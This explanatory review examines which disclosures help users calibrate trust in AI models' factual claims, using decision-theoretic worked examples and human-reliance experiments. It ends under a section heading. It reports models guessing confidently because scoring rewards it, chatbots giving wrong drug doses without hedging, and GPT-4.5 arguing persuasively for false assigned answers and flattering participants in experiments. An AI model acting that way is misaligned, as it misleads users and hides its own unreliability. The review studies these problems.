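# Which disclosures help users judge how far to trust an AI model's factual claims

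## Trusting a model's factual claims to the right degree

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer factual questions fluently, and users often can't quickly check the answers. Developers, lawmakers and product designers offer disclosures meant to help, including the date a model's training data ends, its score on a test of factual questions, a warning that it makes mistakes, a confidence label, a link to a source, and a record of past errors. A disclosure helps if it brings a user's confidence in a claim closer to the probability that the claim is true. That probability varies a great deal from one question to the next, even with the same model.

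A chatbot may give the dose of cefepime, an antibiotic, for a woman whose kidneys have failed in the same assured tone as it names the capital of Kenya, but the dose deserves far less trust. In *User Beware* (2026), Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues put three hard dosing cases, one of them much like this, to six free chatbots between July and September 2025. The doses agreed with the published literature 63% of the time on average, ranging from 28% for Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians. When one investigator put the same question to the same chatbot three times, the highest daily dose could be eleven times the lowest. Only 37% of replies acknowledged any uncertainty. Language models rarely get capitals wrong, because every capital appears many times in the training data, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes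 hallucinations* (2026).

Newer models do better on ordinary medical questions. In November 2026, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reported major factual errors in 2.7% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers to patients' respiratory questions, 5.3% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 7.3% of Grok 4.1's. But trusting every answer equally is still a mistake if a model is less accurate on hard questions than on easy ones. Suppose a chatbot gets 60% of hard questions about doses right and 99% of questions about capitals. If it is asked equal numbers of each, a user who is 80% sure of every answer will be about right on average, but will be much too sure of the doses and waste time checking the capitals.

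### How a model comes to state falsehoods fluently

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word in a large amount of text. Spelling, grammar and the tone of a reference book recur throughout that text, so the model reproduces them almost perfectly. A date of birth that appears only once follows no pattern, but the model can still complete the sentence "She was born on" because dates usually follow those words. The sentence will be equally well formed whether the date is right or wrong, so fluency is very weak evidence of truth.

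Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI when they did the work, express this mathematically. Any model that assigns probabilities to sentences can also crudely sort valid sentences from invalid ones, by counting a sentence as valid if its probability is above some threshold. They show that the model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate at this sorting. A model that hasn't learned a person's birthday can't reliably tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. In a stylised setting, the result implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

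Later training removes many of these errors but not all, and Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the remaining problem to scoring. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which often abstained and made many fewer errors. Telling a model not to guess may not help. In an earlier version of the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

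The answers discussed so far come from training, which can draw only on text from before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date a developer gives as the end of its training data or of its reliable knowledge. Many chatbots can also search the web. Software fetches pages and adds their text to the model's input, and the model uses them along with the question to generate its answer. Searching brings in recent facts and gives the user pages to read. The answer can still be false, because the page may be wrong, the model may misstate it, or the question may have no answer that anyone could find. In the dosing study, every source that the chatbot Perplexity cited was real and suited to the patient, but its doses agreed with the literature only 69% of the time.

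### Trust, reliance and calibration

The vocabulary for this problem comes from research on cockpits, control rooms and other automated workplaces. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) argued that trust guides people's reliance on a machine when they cannot fully understand it, which describes most chatbot users fairly well. Trust is an attitude or belief, while reliance is behavior, such as whether a person copies the dose or repeats the date a chatbot gives, or looks elsewhere. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much.

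Lee and See defined calibration as "the correspondence between a person's trust in the automation and the automation's capabilities" (quoted in *From Process to Evidence*, 2026). A factual claim is a statement in an answer that someone could check and find true or false. Trust in such claims is calibrated when a user's belief matches how often claims of that kind are true. The user who is 80% sure of everything has calibrated trust in the chatbot's answers overall, but not in its answers about doses or its answers about capitals. This user lacks what Lee and See called functional specificity, which means trust that follows the strengths and weaknesses of a system's separate parts.

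Discrimination is the ability to believe true claims more than false ones. Our user believes every claim equally, so they have no discrimination within either subject or across the two.

Overreliance is the behaviour of accepting a model's claim when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting a claim when it is right. Older research called these misuse and disuse, terms that *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces to Parasuraman and Riley in 1997.

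The stakes of a question should affect whether a user relies on an answer, but people often let them affect how much they trust it. One respondent to the survey in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reported trusting an answer 100% when a mistake would not matter and 70 to 80% when it would. Lower stakes don't make an answer more likely to be true, but they should lower the level of belief at which the user acts on it. If accepting a true claim gains 1 and accepting a false one loses L, then accepting a claim that has probability p of being true has a positive expected value when p − L(1 − p) > 0, or p > L/(1 + L). With L = 1, the user needs better than even odds; with L = 19, a plausible order of magnitude for a claim about a dangerous drug, the threshold is 95%. Such a threshold is useful only if the user's estimate of p is roughly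 right. Kalai and colleagues use the same formula to set the point at which a model should answer instead of abstaining.

### Why less overreliance can leave decisions no better

In a hypothetical example, a user sees 100 answers, 50 right and 50 wrong, and must accept or reject each one.

| | Right answers accepted | Right answers rejected (underreliance) | Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | Wrong answers rejected | Correct decisions |
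|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 45 | 5 | 40 | 10 | 55 |
| Warning that makes the user more cautious about everything | 35 | 15 | 30 | 20 | 55 |
| Label that helps the user spot wrong answers | 45 | 5 | 20 | 30 | 75 |

The warning cuts overreliance from 40 answers to 30, which would look like a success in a study that measured only overreliance. But it also triples underreliance. The user becomes more cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the total of correct decisions stays at 55. The label in the last row improves the user's ability to tell them apart, and the total rises. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) reports results close to the middle row for most of the interventions it tested.

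Blanket caution does more harm the more often the model is right. If acceptance rates stay the same but 90 of the 100 answers are right, the user makes 83 correct decisions without the warning (accepting 81 right answers and rejecting 2 wrong ones) and 67 with it. Experimenters often show right and wrong advice in equal numbers, as Bo and colleagues did, to see how people react to both. That is sensible, but it makes caution look less harmful than it would be with a mostly accurate model. However, a count of correct decisions treats all mistakes as equal. Where accepting a false claim does far more harm than rejecting a true one, the warning may be worth having even if it leaves the total unchanged.

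### How experiments measure trust and reliance

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people how much they trust the system, usually on a five- or seven-point scale. A rise in that rating is weak evidence that users have benefited. If people already trust the model more than its record justifies, a rise makes their calibration worse, and if trust rises equally for every answer, they get no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The rating alone also can't show whether trust is too high or too low, because "5 out of 7" doesn't correspond to any accuracy rate. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on the right answers.

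A better question is how likely the answer is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed participants a question with a model's answer and explanation and asked for a probability that the answer was correct. This gives a number to set against the truth, in two ways. For calibration, the researchers group answers by stated probability, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group:

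ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here ECE is the expected calibration error, nₘ is the number of answers in group m, and N is the total number of answers. They measure discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

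The user who is 80% sure of every dose and every capital gets an almost perfect ECE, because average accuracy is 79.5%, but an AUC of only 0.5 if ties count as half. A user who gives every true claim 30% and every false claim 20% has perfect discrimination but very poor calibration. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, penalizes both poor discrimination and poor calibration.

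In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked participants about trust, trustworthiness and estimated accuracy separately for each case, and found that participants could hardly tell them apart. A question about "trust" may therefore measure much the same belief as a request for a probability, but in units that nobody can check.

Other experiments measure what people do. In the usual design, the participant answers alone, sees the model's advice, and answers again; 20 of the 22 experiments in the review used some version of it. People who repeat an answer they already had in mind haven't relied on the model, so Bo and colleagues analyse only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ. They compute how often people switched when the advice was better and how often they kept their first answer when it was not. For numerical answers they use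 weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the model's figure divided by the distance between that figure and the person's first answer. Someone who guesses that a jar holds 400 beans, sees the model's estimate of 800, and changes their answer to 600 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

Counting how often people switch to a model's answer or agree with it doesn't show whether they trust it to the right degree, because the count rises equally when they follow good advice and bad. Such counts are common, and *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers have used them to measure both trust calibration and appropriate reliance, which are different things. Of the 22 experiments, 13 reported overreliance specifically, and 8 reported underreliance. A study that doesn't measure underreliance can't detect the trade-off in the middle row of the table.

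Final accuracy, the share of questions people get right with the model's help, was the most common measure in the review, used in 16 experiments. It is also the easiest to misread. A person who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time scores 90% without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Conversely, in multiple-choice tests by Steyvers and colleagues, people could get better at judging which answers were likely to be wrong without any gain in final accuracy, probably because they had no better answer to replace a doubtful one. Outside the laboratory, a doubtful user could look the fact up, but final accuracy in these tests doesn't reflect that benefit.

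Most of this evidence comes from tasks quite different from reading a chatbot's reply. In the studies the review covered, lay people or paid online participants mainly made yes-or-no choices about a single recommendation, while a chatbot's answer usually contains several claims, some true and some false. Bo and colleagues deliberately used logic puzzles and bean counting instead of questions whose answers a person either knows or doesn't, so that participants could reason about the advice, which a user asking for a drug dose often can't do.

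### Four kinds of disclosure

It helps to sort disclosures by what they describe.

- Some describe the whole model: an overall accuracy figure, a general warning beneath the chat box, or much of a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and limitations.
- Some describe a subject area or a period, such as accuracy broken down by topic, or a knowledge cutoff, which marks off recent events from older ones.
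- Some describe a single claim, either through a confidence indicator (a number, colour or phrase for how likely it is to be right) or through its provenance, such as a cited page or a matching training document.
- Some describe changes over time, such as a correction log, which is a dated public record of errors and what the developer did about them, or a notice that a new model has replaced an old one.

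A single accuracy figure for a whole model is the same whether the user asks about a drug dose or a capital city. It can change how much users trust the model on average, but they have to rely on what they already know to decide which answer to trust more. Information about reliability by subject can help, provided the categories match how reliability varies. Broad medical categories don't, and a single figure for "drug questions" would hide differences both between and within kinds of drug question. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* found average accuracy of 92.7% for Copilot and 97.6% for Gemini on patients' questions about cancer drugs taken by mouth. *Safety in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* found that ChatGPT agreed with guidelines for stopping blood thinners before regional anaesthesia 64% of the time, and Gemini 62%. Even within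 the narrow task of adjusting doses for kidney function, *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche, 2026) found that the quality of 2024 chatbots' answers fell as patients' kidney function worsened.

Claim-level disclosures could in principle help users most, because they can differ between two sentences of the same answer. But someone has to produce a separate signal for each claim, and the signal can be wrong. Notices of change help users judge whether what they have learned about a model still applies. For example, Hambrick and colleagues tested ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-5, and a user who learned from that study to distrust the doses ChatGPT gives needs to know when a different model is answering.

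## What each kind of disclosure could tell a user, in numbers

Suppose a model makes 1,000 factual claims, half about geography and half about drug doses. If 95% of the geography claims and 65% of the dose claims are true, then 800 claims are true and 200 are false, and 175 of the false ones are about doses. These hypothetical numbers allow different disclosures to be compared on one scale. They also give a rough upper limit on how much each disclosure could help, because the example assumes that the user believes the figures and acts on them sensibly, which real people often don't.

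### Scoring the user's beliefs

With no disclosure, the user is 90% sure of every claim. The squared error is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 for a true claim and (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81 for a false one, so the Brier score is

(800 × 0.01 + 200 × 0.81) / 1,000 = 0.17

If the developer publishes the overall accuracy, the user becomes 80% sure of every claim:

(800 × 0.04 + 200 × 0.64) / 1,000 = 0.16

With a figure for each subject, the user can be 95% sure of geography and 65% sure of doses. When belief equals the share p of claims that are true, the average squared error is p(1 − p), so the score is

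0.5 × (0.95 × 0.05) + 0.5 × (0.65 × 0.35) = 0.1375

Finally, suppose a confidence indicator also splits the dose claims into 250 that are 90% true and 250 that are 40% true, and labels them correctly:

0.5 × 0.0475 + 0.25 × 0.09 + 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.10625

The score has three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty is the overall share of true claims times the share of false ones, here 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. No disclosure can change it, because it depends only on the model and the questions. The other two parts are averages over groups of claims, weighted by group size, where each group contains claims the user believes equally. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the user's belief and the group's accuracy. Resolution is the average squared gap between the group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it is zero for a user who believes every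 claim equally. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) showed that the same kind of split works for any score that rewards honest probabilities.

| What the user knows | Uncertainty | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy by subject | 0.16 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1375 |
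| Accuracy by subject, plus the indicator | 0.16 | 0 | 0.05375 | 0.10625 |

The overall figure removes the calibration error and can do nothing more. All the later improvement comes from resolution.

### When a claim is worth checking

A better Brier score matters to a user only if it leads to better decisions. Suppose that checking a claim catches every error, and that the user loses 1 unit by checking and 4 units by missing an error. If a claim has probability q of being false, the user loses 4q units on average by leaving it unchecked. Checking is therefore worthwhile when 4q > 1, or when the claim is more than 25% likely to be false.

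Weather forecasters use the same rule in their cost-loss model, which Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* explains. A user who can pay C to protect against a possible loss L should do so when the probability of the bad event exceeds C/L. For an AI model's factual claims, the bad event is a false claim and the protection is checking it.

| What the user knows | Claims checked | Errors left | Total cost |
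|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 200 | 800 |
| Overall accuracy | 0 | 200 | 800 |
| Accuracy by subject | 500 (all doses) | 25 | 500 + 100 = 600 |
| Accuracy by subject, plus the indicator | 250 (the doubtful doses) | 50 | 250 + 200 = 450 |

The overall figure makes the user perfectly calibrated but saves nothing. It raises their estimate of the chance of error from 10% to 20%, but both are below 25%, so they still check no claims. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) illustrates the same point with a forecaster who predicts a 40% chance of rain on days when the true chance is 20%, and 60% when it is 80%. The expected calibration error is 0.2, which is large, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not makes the same choices as they would with perfect forecasts.

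Checking everything would cost 1,000, so a user who knows only the overall accuracy does best to check nothing. A user who knew which claims were false would check only those, at a cost of 200, which is 600 less than the cost of checking nothing. Richardson measures a forecast's value as the share of this possible saving that it delivers. The subject figures deliver a third of it (200 out of 600), and the indicator brings this to 58%.

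Compared with checking nothing, checking a false claim gives a net gain of 3 (the loss of 4 avoided, minus 1 for the check), and checking a true claim loses 1. The subject figures lead the user to check 175 false claims and 325 true ones, for a net gain of 525 − 325 = 200. With the indicator, the user checks 150 false claims and 100 true ones, for a net gain of 350. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) derives the general version, which implies that warnings must become more selective as errors become rarer. When 20% of claims are false, a warning gives a net gain if it flags false claims at more than 1.33 times the rate at which it flags true ones. When 2% are false, the ratio must exceed 16. A more accurate model therefore needs a much more selective indicator, unless its errors also do more harm.

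The indicator leaves 50 errors, compared with 25 for the subject figures. The user is still better off with the indicator, because avoiding the extra 25 errors would take 250 more checks. But the errors might harm someone else, such as a patient whose nurse looks up the dose, and that person would prefer the subject figures alone. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study when advice makes a rational person's final decisions worse by discouraging them from gathering information. They prove that this can't happen when there are only two possible states, such as true and false, and the cost of information depends on how much uncertainty it removes. The example doesn't meet the second condition, since every check costs 1. With three or more states, advice can make decisions worse even when that condition is met.

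A check is also useful only if it could change what the user does. Someone who would see a doctor regardless of what the chatbot says gains nothing from verifying its answer first. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested whether language models follow this rule when they rely on an imperfect partner. In 32 scenarios the best choice was to skip an optional test, but six of the seven models often paid for one. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 29 of the 32. Of the 108 unnecessary tests the models bought, 61 would have had no value even if they had been free. GPT-5.6 Sol did far better, choosing the best action at all three stages in 314 of the benchmark's 324 scenarios.

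### Users with different stakes

The 0.01 improvement from the overall figure does help some users. If an error costs 6, checking is worthwhile above a 16.7% chance of error. With the overall figure, the user checks everything, at a cost of 1,000, instead of checking nothing, at a cost of 1,200. If an error costs 30, users check everything even without a disclosure, and none of the disclosures saves anything.

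Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that, apart from a constant factor, the Brier score is the extra loss from acting on imperfect beliefs, averaged over all ratios of C to L from 0 to 1. In the example, the whole 0.01 comes from users whose loss from an error (L) is between 5 and 10 times the burden of a check (C). Everyone else would have acted the same way anyway. Flores and colleagues suggest averaging only over ratios that users plausibly have.

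Those ratios tend to be low for weather forecasts. Richardson cites estimates of 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. If a wrong dose is 20 to 50 times as bad as having to look it up, which seems conservative for a dangerous drug, checking is worthwhile once the chance of error exceeds 2% to 5%. The user should then check every dose claim in the example, even those labeled 90%. A disclosure could save this user work only by identifying claims that are almost certainly true.

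The rule also assumes that users care only about their average loss. Stephenson shows that people who want to avoid a very large total loss should accept more false alarms than the rule recommends, because extra checks make the total less variable.

### What breaks the gain

All these savings depend on the figures being right for the user's questions. Suppose a developer tests doses with textbook questions that are easier than real ones, and reports 85% accuracy when users get 65%. The user puts the chance of error at 15%, stops checking doses, and pays 800 again. Their Brier score is 0.1575, slightly better than with the correct overall figure, so a study that measured only beliefs could miss the problem.

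Old figures can do similar damage by leading users to check too much. If the developer switches to a model that gets 85% of doses right, a user who still relies on the 65% figure checks all 500 dose claims, for a total loss of 600. Checking none of them would bring the loss down to 400, so a notice of the change that gave the new figure would spare this user a loss of 200.

A badly calibrated indicator can be worse than no indicator. Take the same two groups of dose claims, but with labels of 95% and 80% instead of 90% and 40%. Someone who believes the labels sees no claim with more than a 20% chance of error, checks nothing, and pays 800. The subject figures alone would have kept the cost at 600. The calibration error is now 0.040625, and the Brier score is

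0.16 + 0.040625 − 0.05375 = 0.146875

Resolution hasn't changed, because the indicator still separates the two groups. A user who learned from experience that "80%" means 40% would pay 450, and the developer could achieve the same result by correcting the labels. But *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) points out that relabelling can't create a distinction the indicator doesn't already make. If the indicator showed 65% for every dose claim, it would be perfectly calibrated but add nothing to the subject figures.

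Users may also struggle to tell which subject a question belongs to. A question about which malaria tablets to take in Kenya involves both medicine and geography. If users misclassify a random 20% of each subject's claims, they leave 100 dose claims unchecked and check 100 geography claims unnecessarily, and the cost rises from 600 to 720. If they misclassify a third, the saving disappears. These two categories are fairly easy to tell apart, but finer ones that follow the model's accuracy more closely would probably be harder to use.

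If a check costs 1.5, the threshold for checking rises to 37.5%. Dose claims as a whole are only 35% likely to be false, so the subject figures no longer change any decision and the cost goes back to 800. The indicator still lowers it to 575. A check that costs 1 but catches only 60% of errors has much the same effect, because it is worthwhile only when 4 × 0.6 × q > 1, or when q is above about 42%.

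Some checks also flag true claims as false. If a checker catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones, about two-thirds of its flags on geography claims will be mistaken, compared with 7% on the doubtful dose claims. *HALLMARK* (2026) describes this problem in language models that verify citations. These models cost about a hundred times as much as simpler rule-based tools and are worth using mainly where errors are common or a person reviews the flags.

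### What the user already knows

A pharmacist who already checks every dose gains nothing from accuracy figures for each subject. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the marginal value of an AI system's information as how much it could reduce an ideal user's expected loss, given what the user already knows. The actual benefit is this value minus a penalty for using the information badly, so it can be negative. Suppose the pharmacist reads that the model is 80% accurate overall, applies that figure to doses, and stops checking them. The figure had no marginal value for the pharmacist, and misusing it raises the expected loss from 600 to 800.

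Even perfectly calibrated labels can mislead people who have knowledge of their own. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that there are cases in which no sensible-looking way of combining the two gives the best decisions. For example, suppose the pharmacist finds half of the claims in each group plausible:

| Label | True among claims the pharmacist finds plausible | True among claims the pharmacist doubts | True overall |
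|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| 80% | 70% | 90% | 80% |

Both labels are right on average, and claims the pharmacist finds plausible are true more often overall. But with the 25% rule, the pharmacist should accept a plausible claim labelled 60% and check a plausible claim labelled 80%. Few people would discover that they should trust the lower label more in this case. One remedy is to calibrate the labels separately for each level of the user's own confidence, though a chatbot would first have to find out how confident the user is.

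### Measuring how much of the gain people get

The usual definition of overreliance depends on hindsight. In the main example, even an ideal user with the indicator accepts 50 false claims, because checking everything would be worse overall. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares people with an ideal user who has the same information. It defines overreliance as choosing the model's answer over one's own more often than the ideal user would when the two answers differ.

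They then divide the lost payoff in two. Reliance loss comes from following the model too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. The same division works for checking. The indicator can save an ideal user 350. Someone who checks only 125 of the 250 doubtful dose claims pays 625, losing half of that saving by checking too little. Someone who checks 250 claims at random checks the right number but pays 850, more than with no disclosure. All of that user's loss is discrimination loss, so advice to check more or less often wouldn't fix it.

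Guo and colleagues applied their method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with a model's help. Participants followed the model too often, but this caused very little loss. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, participants who saw the model's accuracy had less discrimination loss than those who saw a heatmap explaining its predictions, and similar reliance loss. So an overall accuracy figure may help people discriminate after all if they can weigh it against their own judgement of each case, which the user in the main example could not do.

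But better information doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) found that calibrating a model's scores was not enough to bring people's decisions into line with them. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 11% of participants said they never verify what a chatbot tells them. If they also accept every answer, they would pay 800 in the example whatever the developer disclosed.

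## How people judge a model's claims without specific disclosures

In the example above, the user with no disclosure was 90% sure of every claim and checked none. Real users can judge claims by what they already know about the subject and by whether the model's earlier answers turned out to be right. A disclosure is useful only if it helps them judge claims better than they could this way.

Access to a model seems to make people less willing to admit that they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say “I don't know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The questions were designed so that the AI's advice was wrong. Access to it cut "I don't know" responses from 44% to 3% and correct answers from 27% to 9%, according to a news report by Constantin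 (2026), *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. Wrong advice would be expected to reduce accuracy somewhat, but people's confidence also nearly doubled. They stopped declining to answer even when the advice appeared without their asking for it. Rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones made people follow the advice less and decline more often, though still far less often than people without AI.

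### Learning from an adviser's record

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people become more careful once they have seen a model make mistakes. They ran four experiments and published their hypotheses and analysis plans before analysing any data. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, choosing between two options and rating their confidence from 0 to 100%. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. The researchers chose hard questions, and 90 students in a trial run got 47% right, about the same as guessing.

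Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers told it to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible and allowed it to say false things. On the first four questions, a "helpful" adviser always argued for the right answer, a "mixed" one did so twice, and an "unhelpful" one never did. Each agreed with the participant's original answer on two of the four, so participants couldn't judge it by how often it agreed with them. On the fifth question the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. In some experiments participants also got feedback by seeing the correct answer after each conversation.

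| Experiment | Participants | Adviser | Feedback | Switched to helpful adviser | Switched to mixed adviser | Switched to unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 | GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 420 | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | (same) | GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | 386 | GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | (same) | Another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

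Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right all four times. The first two experiments ran at different times, so their participants might have differed in some relevant way. Experiment 3 removed this problem by assigning feedback at random. It also made persuasion harder, because the fifth question was the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the model always argued for a false answer. The table's Experiment 3 results come from the 203 participants who had conversations; the others saw only a one-line message naming an answer. The difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that people preferred the unhelpful adviser.

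The researchers had warned participants that the adviser "may not always be correct" and told them to think critically about what it said. Everyone in the conversations received this warning, so the experiments can't show whether it had any effect. But it clearly didn't substitute for feedback, since 89% of people in Experiment 2 still switched to the answer of an adviser that had been wrong every time.

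### How much people should have followed the adviser

These figures can be compared with a rough calculation. Someone who starts with no idea how accurate an adviser is, and then sees it get four questions right, should estimate about a 5/6 chance that its next answer is right. On the initial questions, participants were right only 55% of the time when they were at least 90% confident. If a confident participant and a helpful adviser disagree, and their errors are independent, the adviser has about an 80% chance of being right.

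The 67% who followed the helpful adviser in Experiment 3 acted reasonably, even though all of them gave up a correct answer. They had just learned that two of the four earlier answers they had been confident about were wrong and that the adviser had been right about both. This is still overreliance by the definition used here, but an ideal user with the same information would have done the same.

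When a question has two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the user can pick the other option. After the unhelpful adviser has given four wrong answers out of four, the same calculation gives at most a 17% chance that it is right about the next question. Yet in Experiment 1, where people were very unsure of their own answers, 61% switched, compared with about 40% expected from random changes of mind. In Experiment 3, where people were confident, 21% switched, which was not significantly more than chance would produce.

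People learned from feedback which adviser to trust, but not which of that adviser's claims to trust. In Experiment 1, 96% of people accepted a wrong answer when the helpful adviser argued for it on the last question. A model's good record can therefore make people more likely to accept its occasional errors.

### Telling true claims from false ones

A model's arguments give people only limited help in telling its true claims from its false ones. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which a model disagreed with the participant and its record gave no clue to whether it was right this time. People switched to the model's answer 81% of the time when it was true and 71% of the time when it was false. Most of this advantage for true answers came from people who were already confident. The researchers estimate that it was about 1 percentage point for someone at 50% on the confidence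 scale and 17 points for someone at 90%. The advantage nearly disappears when people are unsure, and people often ask chatbots about things they don't know. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, likewise found no consistent advantage for truth over falsehood in conversations with AI.

Conversation made the model more persuasive overall. In Experiment 3, 42% of people switched after a conversation, compared with 17% of those who saw only the one-line message. People who rated themselves more expert in a subject were no better at resisting the model, although those who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly better. People were also more likely to switch if the model flattered them in its first message, but the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause.

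Some people noticed errors without becoming warier of the adviser. On the early questions of Experiment 2, where participants were confident, they accepted the helpful adviser's answer in 83% of disagreements and the unhelpful adviser's in 53%. By the last question, this difference had disappeared. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

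Participants were more sceptical of the unhelpful adviser in their ratings than in their behaviour. After Experiment 2, they correctly reported that it had made more errors than the helpful one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet they had followed both about equally on the last question. In Experiment 1, they rated the unhelpful adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, but most still took its advice on the last question.

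### Trust starts high

In Experiment 4, 263 participants made decisions with advice from either GPT-5 or one of 123 other participants. The researchers assigned both kinds of adviser an answer to defend, and everyone who made decisions got feedback. Across all five questions, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. The gap was wider when the adviser disagreed with them on the first question, before either kind of adviser had a track record, with 83% ending up agreeing with GPT-5 and 50% with the human adviser.

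This result doesn't show that people would trust a chatbot over a doctor, because the human advisers were not experts and in 48% of cases had to argue against their own original answer. The researchers didn't tell participants whether the adviser was a person or a machine, although 94% of those who talked to the model guessed correctly. The model's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' and used far more mathematics, so people may have been responding to better arguments rather than to the fact that the adviser was an AI.

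A good record made participants more likely to switch to an adviser's answer, and the effect was much larger for models than for human advisers. Participants switched to the helpful model's answer 90% of the time and to the mixed model's 55% of the time. The corresponding figures for human advisers, 51% and 45%, did not differ significantly. One possible reason is that human advisers often explained even correct answers badly.

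Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in models starts high and is lost rather than gained. This fits the finding by Steyvers and colleagues that people tend to overestimate how often a model's answers are right. But good feedback may also add some trust. In Experiment 3, 67% of people followed the helpful adviser when they had feedback, compared with 38% when they didn't. In Experiment 4, switching rose from 74% on the first question to 90% after a perfect record in a comparison that allowed for how often the model argued for the truth. Another version of the analysis was less clear.

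### How far these results apply

The first three experiments used undergraduates at one American university. Experiment 4 used American adults recruited online, with an average age of 37, but it had no group without feedback. The finding that people fail to learn without feedback therefore comes only from students. The students had five short conversations in a single session, whereas regular users may have hundreds over several months. They also weren't paid extra for being right, and the results of Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that paying them would reduce overreliance without eliminating it.

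The instruction to persuade probably matters more. A chatbot without that instruction may hedge when it is wrong, or back down when a user objects, and GPT-4.5 sometimes did this despite its instructions. Participants who disagreed with a model switched 71% of the time if it held its position but 8% if it conceded. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to everyday use. The difference between participants with and without feedback is more reliable because the model had the same instructions in both groups.

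### Conversational style and a button for checking

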